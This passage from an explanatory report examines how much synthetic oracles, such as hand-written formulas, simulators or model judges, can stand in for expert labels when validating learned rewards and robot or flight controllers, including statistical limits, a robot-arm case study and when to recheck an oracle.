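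They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges. The judge's labels can then at most double the value of the expert labels. This limit is likely to matter for learned rewards, because a team usually learns a reward hoping it will match experts better than a hand-written formula does. If it does, the formula is less accurate than the learned reward, so an oracle based on the formula can at most double the value of the expert labels. If the formula matches experts better, the team could often train the controller on the formula instead.

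A formula that often disagrees with the experts saves almost no human labels. The formula in the drone study agreed with the annotator on 60.7% of pairs. If a learned reward agreed with the annotator on 80%, and the two made mistakes independently, adding the formula's labels to 200 human labels would estimate the reward's agreement at most as precisely as about 206 human labels alone.

In experiments with language models, Dorner and colleagues found possible gains below a factor of two in almost every case. The exceptions all involved a leading model judging a much weaker one. The proofs assume random sampling, so choosing expert labels more cleverly may save somewhat more.

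These limits also affect how many expert labels a study needs. Estimating an agreement rate of 79% to within 3 points takes about 710 expert labels alone. With a very large number of oracle labels, it would still take about 620 expert labels if ρ² is 0.12 and 445 if ρ² is 0.37. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for these calculations and warns that treating predicted labels as real ones leads researchers to collect too few real ones. In the example, a team making this mistake would report 90% agreement with a margin of 0.8 points, when the true figure is probably near 78%.

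### Evidence from physical robots

The closest evidence on approving a controller comes from *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), which combined a few trials on a physical robot arm with many simulated ones. The physical trials stood in for the experts and the simulator for the oracle, so the study tests the statistical method but not how well a formula matches human judgement.

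The arm had to pick up toy kitchen items and put them in the right place. For one policy, the researchers tested 60 objects both physically and in simulation, then tested up to 700 more in simulation only. The physical and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. The combined method narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 and saved just over 25% of the physical trials. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.72 could save at most about half. The researchers used intervals that remain valid in small samples, which probably explains part of the difference.

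For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers left out one of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped.

Even a saving of a quarter applies only to an average score. If a dangerous fault affects one run in 1,000, 200 expert-checked runs have an 82% chance of containing no example of it, and the correction can't account for a fault that the experts never saw.

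### When a passed check expires

An oracle that agrees with one group of experts on one set of trajectories may not agree with other experts or on other trajectories. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing a judge separately in each domain where a team will use it. They don't discuss how long a passing result remains valid, but a team would have good reason to repeat the test after any of four kinds of change.

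A new policy, whether from more training or a new algorithm, can behave in ways that the experts' sample didn't contain. The size of the oracle's bias can also vary between rewards or policies, so a correction of 12 points for one reward may be wrong for another.

**A new task.** An oracle that judges level flight well may know nothing about landing.

A synthetic oracle may not work at a new site. Another hospital may have different patients and protocols, and another airspace may have different routes. Even a small difference can matter, since in the robot study, leaving out one starting position made the simulator useless.

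If a hospital revises its guidelines, the old labels become out of date even if the policy and the patients stay the same. The team can ask experts to relabel part of the old sample to see whether their judgements have changed.

Between full checks, a small random sample can give an early warning. Suppose the oracle used to match an expert on 85% of pairs, and the team now tests 50 new ones. If nothing has changed, the chance of 37 or fewer matches is only about 3%, so that result should prompt a full check. If the true rate has fallen to 70%, this rule will detect the fall about 78% of the time, but it will often miss smaller declines.

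### The case for relying mainly on oracles

One reason to use an oracle is scale. The fast-jet experiments needed 90,000 comparisons, more than any group of pilots was likely to supply. More labels reduce random error but don't correct the oracle's own mistakes, as the 12-point error in the example with 5,000 pairs shows.

Repeatability is a better argument for using a synthetic oracle. *EuroExec* (2026), a study in which people assessed language models on executive decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would give different numbers, and describes how adding newer models becomes impractical once an organisation loses access to the original experts. A formula gives the same answers years later, but it also repeats the same errors. A team can also preserve part of an expert evaluation by keeping the trajectories, labels and written reasons. The team can then test new oracles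 against the old labels, although new policies will still need new labels.

An oracle also provides a known answer, which is a decisive advantage in research on learning methods. That answer is much less useful to a hospital or an airline, because it is only what the formula's author wrote down.

### The case against

The main objection is that much of what experts know is tacit, so a formula will leave it out. Defenders of oracles can reply that experts' comments make some of this knowledge explicit. A simulation could approximate even the air traffic instructors' standard for safety. Writing a standard down also exposes it to criticism, whereas an unwritten one may include a bias towards familiar methods. This reply is convincing when experts can explain their standard if asked, but not when they can only recognise good performance when they see it.

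Critics also argue that an oracle can't penalise a harm that nobody listed. Experts can miss such a harm too, especially if it is rare. This is a good reason to use an oracle as well as experts, but not to replace them. Someone, such as an expert, has to notice a new kind of harm before the team can add it to the oracle's formula and search thousands of other runs for it.
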